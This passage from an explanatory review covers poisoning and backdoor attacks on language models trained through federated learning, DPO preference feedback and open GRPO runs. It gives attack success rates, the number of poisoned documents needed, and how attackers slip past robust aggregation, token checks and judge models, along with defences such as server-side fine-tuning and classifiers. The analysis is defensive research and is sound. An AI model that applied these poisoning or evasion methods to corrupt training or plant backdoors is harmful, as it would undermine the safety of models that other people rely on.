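| LMSYS-Chat | None | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
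| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 43.3% | 11.4% | 4.19 |
| WildChat | None | 79.0% | 43.3% | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.7% | 12.3% | 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 30.6% | 5.8% | 4.40 |

Helpfulness barely changed, so an operator who tested only ordinary requests would have noticed little. The MD-Judge score fell by at most 54.8 percentage points, so the 70% reduction reported in the paper's abstract fits these results only as a relative fall.

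Six robust aggregation rules, including Krum, the median and DnC, did little to help, and none raised the MD-Judge score by more than 5.4 points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious updates look alike because honest clients train the model to answer requests in detail, and malicious clients train it to do the same with harmful requests. When the group compared the angles between ten clients' updates, the malicious ones formed no visible cluster. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients.

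Small rounds probably made filtering harder too. If the server picks three of ten clients each round and three of the ten are malicious, attackers have a majority in 18% of rounds, and a rule that relies on an honest majority can't work then. Krum, if set to allow for one attacker among three updates, also has no neighbours to compare each update with (3 − 1 − 2 = 0).

The group's remedy, which doesn't require finding the attackers, is for the server to fine-tune the finished model after the last round. This takes 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which include ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. In the test with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, examples generated by a separate language model raised the MD-Judge score from 26.0% to 84.2%, well above the score without an attack. Examples from existing datasets raised it only to 44.2%. Examples generated by the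 attacked model raised it to 72.9% but lowered helpfulness to 3.73.

This repair works because the operator knows roughly which requests the model should refuse. It is less likely to remove a backdoor, because the operator doesn't know the trigger and so can't include it in the examples.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, using LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. The MD-Judge score fell from 75.8% to 20.8% when two of the ten clients were malicious, and to 14.8% when three were. With three malicious clients, the score was still only between 11% and 21% under seven robust aggregation rules.

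But the group also found that a server can distinguish the malicious updates if it has labelled examples to learn from. Before training begins, the server fits a simple classifier to adapters from simulated honest and malicious clients:

$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c)$$

Here $x$ is the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices, scaled to length 1. The classifier learns $a$ and $c$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability $s$ that the client is malicious. The server gives suspicious clients less weight. Three versions of this defence brought the MD-Judge score back to between 66% and 77%.

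The simulated attackers used the same data sources as the real ones, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises unfamiliar attacks. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier needs retraining for each base model, that clients must start their adapters from the same random values, and that the classifier can become less reliable as the global model changes. The most effective version avoids the last problem by having each client train a second adapter only for inspection. But a client that writes its own messages could train that adapter on harmless data.

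### Backdoors in jointly trained language models

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five backdoor methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. In one task, the attackers trained the model to respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. With Llama 2 and plain averaging, the attack success rate ranged from 44% to 92%, depending on the method. Without the trigger, at most 3% of answers were negative.

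FLAME, one of the better defences in the image tests, left success rates of 49% to 88%. It caught only 16% of malicious updates and rejected half of the honest ones. Xi Chen and colleagues explain that honest clients' updates vary widely, while malicious ones resemble each other because they share a goal. Their defence therefore looks for clients that agree too closely:

1. The server links every pair of clients whose updates have a cosine above 0.8.
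2. It describes each client by its position in the resulting network, such as how many links it has and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.
3. It clusters these descriptions and discards clients that don't fit the majority.

On this task, the defence caught 95.5% of malicious updates, wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones, and reduced the attack's success rate with Llama 2 to zero. Ye's group had found no such cluster, probably because its attackers trained on many different harmful answers instead of one trigger. Attackers who knew about the defence could also vary their updates to avoid forming a cluster.

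Some other results raise doubts about the experiment. When the attackers trained Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, it complied 43% to 57% of the time with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. Such similar rates indicate general damage to safety training more than a hidden backdoor. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about 256,000 under plain averaging. Random guessing would score about 152,000 for the model with the largest vocabulary and 32,000 for the other two. Either training had badly damaged the models or the measurement was faulty.

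A backdoor can also enter without any malicious client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied honest clients that unknowingly train on poisoned examples from public sources. Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna 7B or Llama 2 7B to answer trivia questions. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread across all clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. At 2%, it was still above 70%.

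The paper's abstract calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but in its own tests Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. FreqFed, which filters updates by analysing their frequencies, did badly in Xi Chen's tests, where attackers enlarged their updates slightly and honest clients' data differed. In both studies the poisoned data stayed in use throughout training, so neither gives a backdoor lifespan to compare with those in the *Neurotoxin* study.

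Attackers with fewer clients or less specific goals have had weaker results. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained the model to refuse requests about a chosen topic. When 10% of clients were malicious, the model refused less than 10% of those requests, whether the attackers poisoned only their data or their updates too.

*FedLNS* (2026) tested attacks that make a language model worse in general. As the malicious share rose from zero to 40%, perplexity rose by 28% under plain averaging, 48% with norm bounding and 15% with FLAME. The models were already very poor. Even with the paper's own defence and no attack, perplexity was 1,247, whereas a good model would score in the tens or lower. The attacks could affect a capable model quite differently.

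### Poisoned preference feedback

Developers also train language models on preferences, which they collect by having people pick the better of two answers to a request. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores the language model's answers during training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found that malicious annotators could easily plant a trigger word in the reward model, but that passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder.

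Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes that obstacle because it trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of $m$, so a false label pushes the model towards the worse answer.

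Correct labels can limit the damage. If 60% of the labels for a pair are correct and 40% are swapped, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.6$, so the model still shifts slightly towards the better answer. If every label for a certain kind of request is wrong, there are no correct labels to counteract them, which is the same advantage that edge-case backdoors exploit.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *FedDetox*. Ten clients, two selected per round, used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful, with labels that favoured the unsafe answer, and the rest came from a dataset of safe instructions. After 100 rounds, the model complied with 30.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 10.8% before training. It scored 33.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, compared with 45.8% after training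 on clean preferences.

The group's defence runs on the client. A small classifier flags harmful requests, and the client then makes a refusal the preferred answer and the original answer the rejected one. This reduced compliance to 14.0%, while deleting the flagged examples instead left it at 25.6%. Zhu and colleagues assumed that clients didn't know their data was harmful and would run the filter faithfully, but a malicious client could switch it off.

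Filtering on the server is especially difficult when people honestly disagree. *Vision Paper* (2026), on training language models across many parties, gives the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Their updates may be indistinguishable, and no existing method solves this. The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients to make attacks harder, though this does not resolve the ambiguity.

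Companies that collect feedback centrally face a related risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user could insert false facts into a model for all its users, using only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons.

### Training runs open to anyone

Some projects let outsiders join a training run over the internet. Contributors may submit gradients, as in Nous Research's Psyche network, or answers they generate with the model, as in INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained in 2025. Prime Intellect built a scheme called TOPLOC to check answers from machines it didn't trust.

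*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) notes that systems that exchange gradients are open to the attacks known from federated learning. But if such a system trains on public text, another machine can repeat a contributor's calculation and compare the result, a check that federated learning rules out.

Blagoev's group, partly based at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, tested attacks on systems that exchange answers. These systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model produces several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final answer and format are correct and 0 otherwise. Each answer then receives a score relative to its group:

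$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 3 of 12 answers are correct, each of those three scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7. Every word in an answer gets the same score. A contributor can therefore add an unwanted phrase to a correct solution, and training will reinforce the phrase along with the mathematics.

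*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO gives an attacker no preference labels to corrupt when one organisation runs all of the training. If the training accepts answers from strangers, an attacker can try to poison the model by submitting harmful ones.

In the main experiments, one of four contributors was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how honest contributors' models behaved within 100 training steps, and whether two checks helped. The token check rejects an answer if any token in it is not among the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The judge is a separate 14-billion-parameter model used to detect malicious content.

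| Unwanted behaviour | Without checks | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a fixed phrase | Almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Claiming that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Failed | Attack faded after about 50 steps |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

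The token check misses the false sum because "5" is one of the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It misses long answers because the attacker generates answers with the model itself and submits the longest correct one. A length limit would help, though it could also cut off honest participants' reasoning.

The judge has drawbacks too. In a separate test, it accepted fewer than 4% of the malicious answers but only 75% of good solutions. A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the good solutions but also 37% of the answers containing the inserted phrase. If every machine used the same model and could reproduce calculations exactly, another contributor could verify each answer completely, but Blagoev and colleagues didn't implement this. The attackers in their experiments also didn't try to fool the judge.

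The risk also depends on how the system divides the work. Attacks failed at very low malicious shares when several contributors answered the same question. Reducing the malicious share made little difference when each contributor chose its own questions and supplied all the answers to them, because the attacker controlled every answer in the group that determined the scores.

### Would 250 poisoned documents be enough?

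In ordinary centralised training, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack.

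This doesn't carry over directly to federated averaging, because the server multiplies each client's update by that client's weight. Suppose one client holds all 250 poisoned examples, and a single pass over them moves its copy of the model 250 units towards the backdoor. With ten equal clients, the global model moves 25 units per round, so it takes ten rounds to match one pass in a central run. With 1,000 clients, it takes 1,000 rounds. Extra honest clients therefore dilute the attack, whereas extra clean documents did not. This estimate overstates the attacker's progress because it ignores honest training that undoes the change between rounds.

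The trivia experiments by Haodong Zhao and colleagues fit this reasoning. When one client in ten had 10% of its examples poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time. The number of poisoned examples also quadrupled, so that comparison alone doesn't show that the number of clients mattered. But when all ten clients had 2% of their examples poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time, with half as many poisoned examples in total as in the four-client test. Once a client's copy of the model has learned the backdoor, more poisoned examples on that client probably add little.

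Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, federated learning would make the attack harder still, because clients in the same round start from the same global model and the server merges their updates into one step.

The finding is more relevant to an open run that averages gradients after every step, which is effectively central training with very large batches. If all contributors use the same public text, 250 poisoned web pages could have much the same effect as in a central run. A malicious client could also overcome the dilution with model replacement, unless the server limits the length of updates.

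Federated projects can also inherit a backdoor from the model they start with. It would sit in the frozen matrix $W_0$, which the clients never send back, so no filter on their updates could find it. Souly's group found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but didn't test whether such a backdoor survives realistic safety training.
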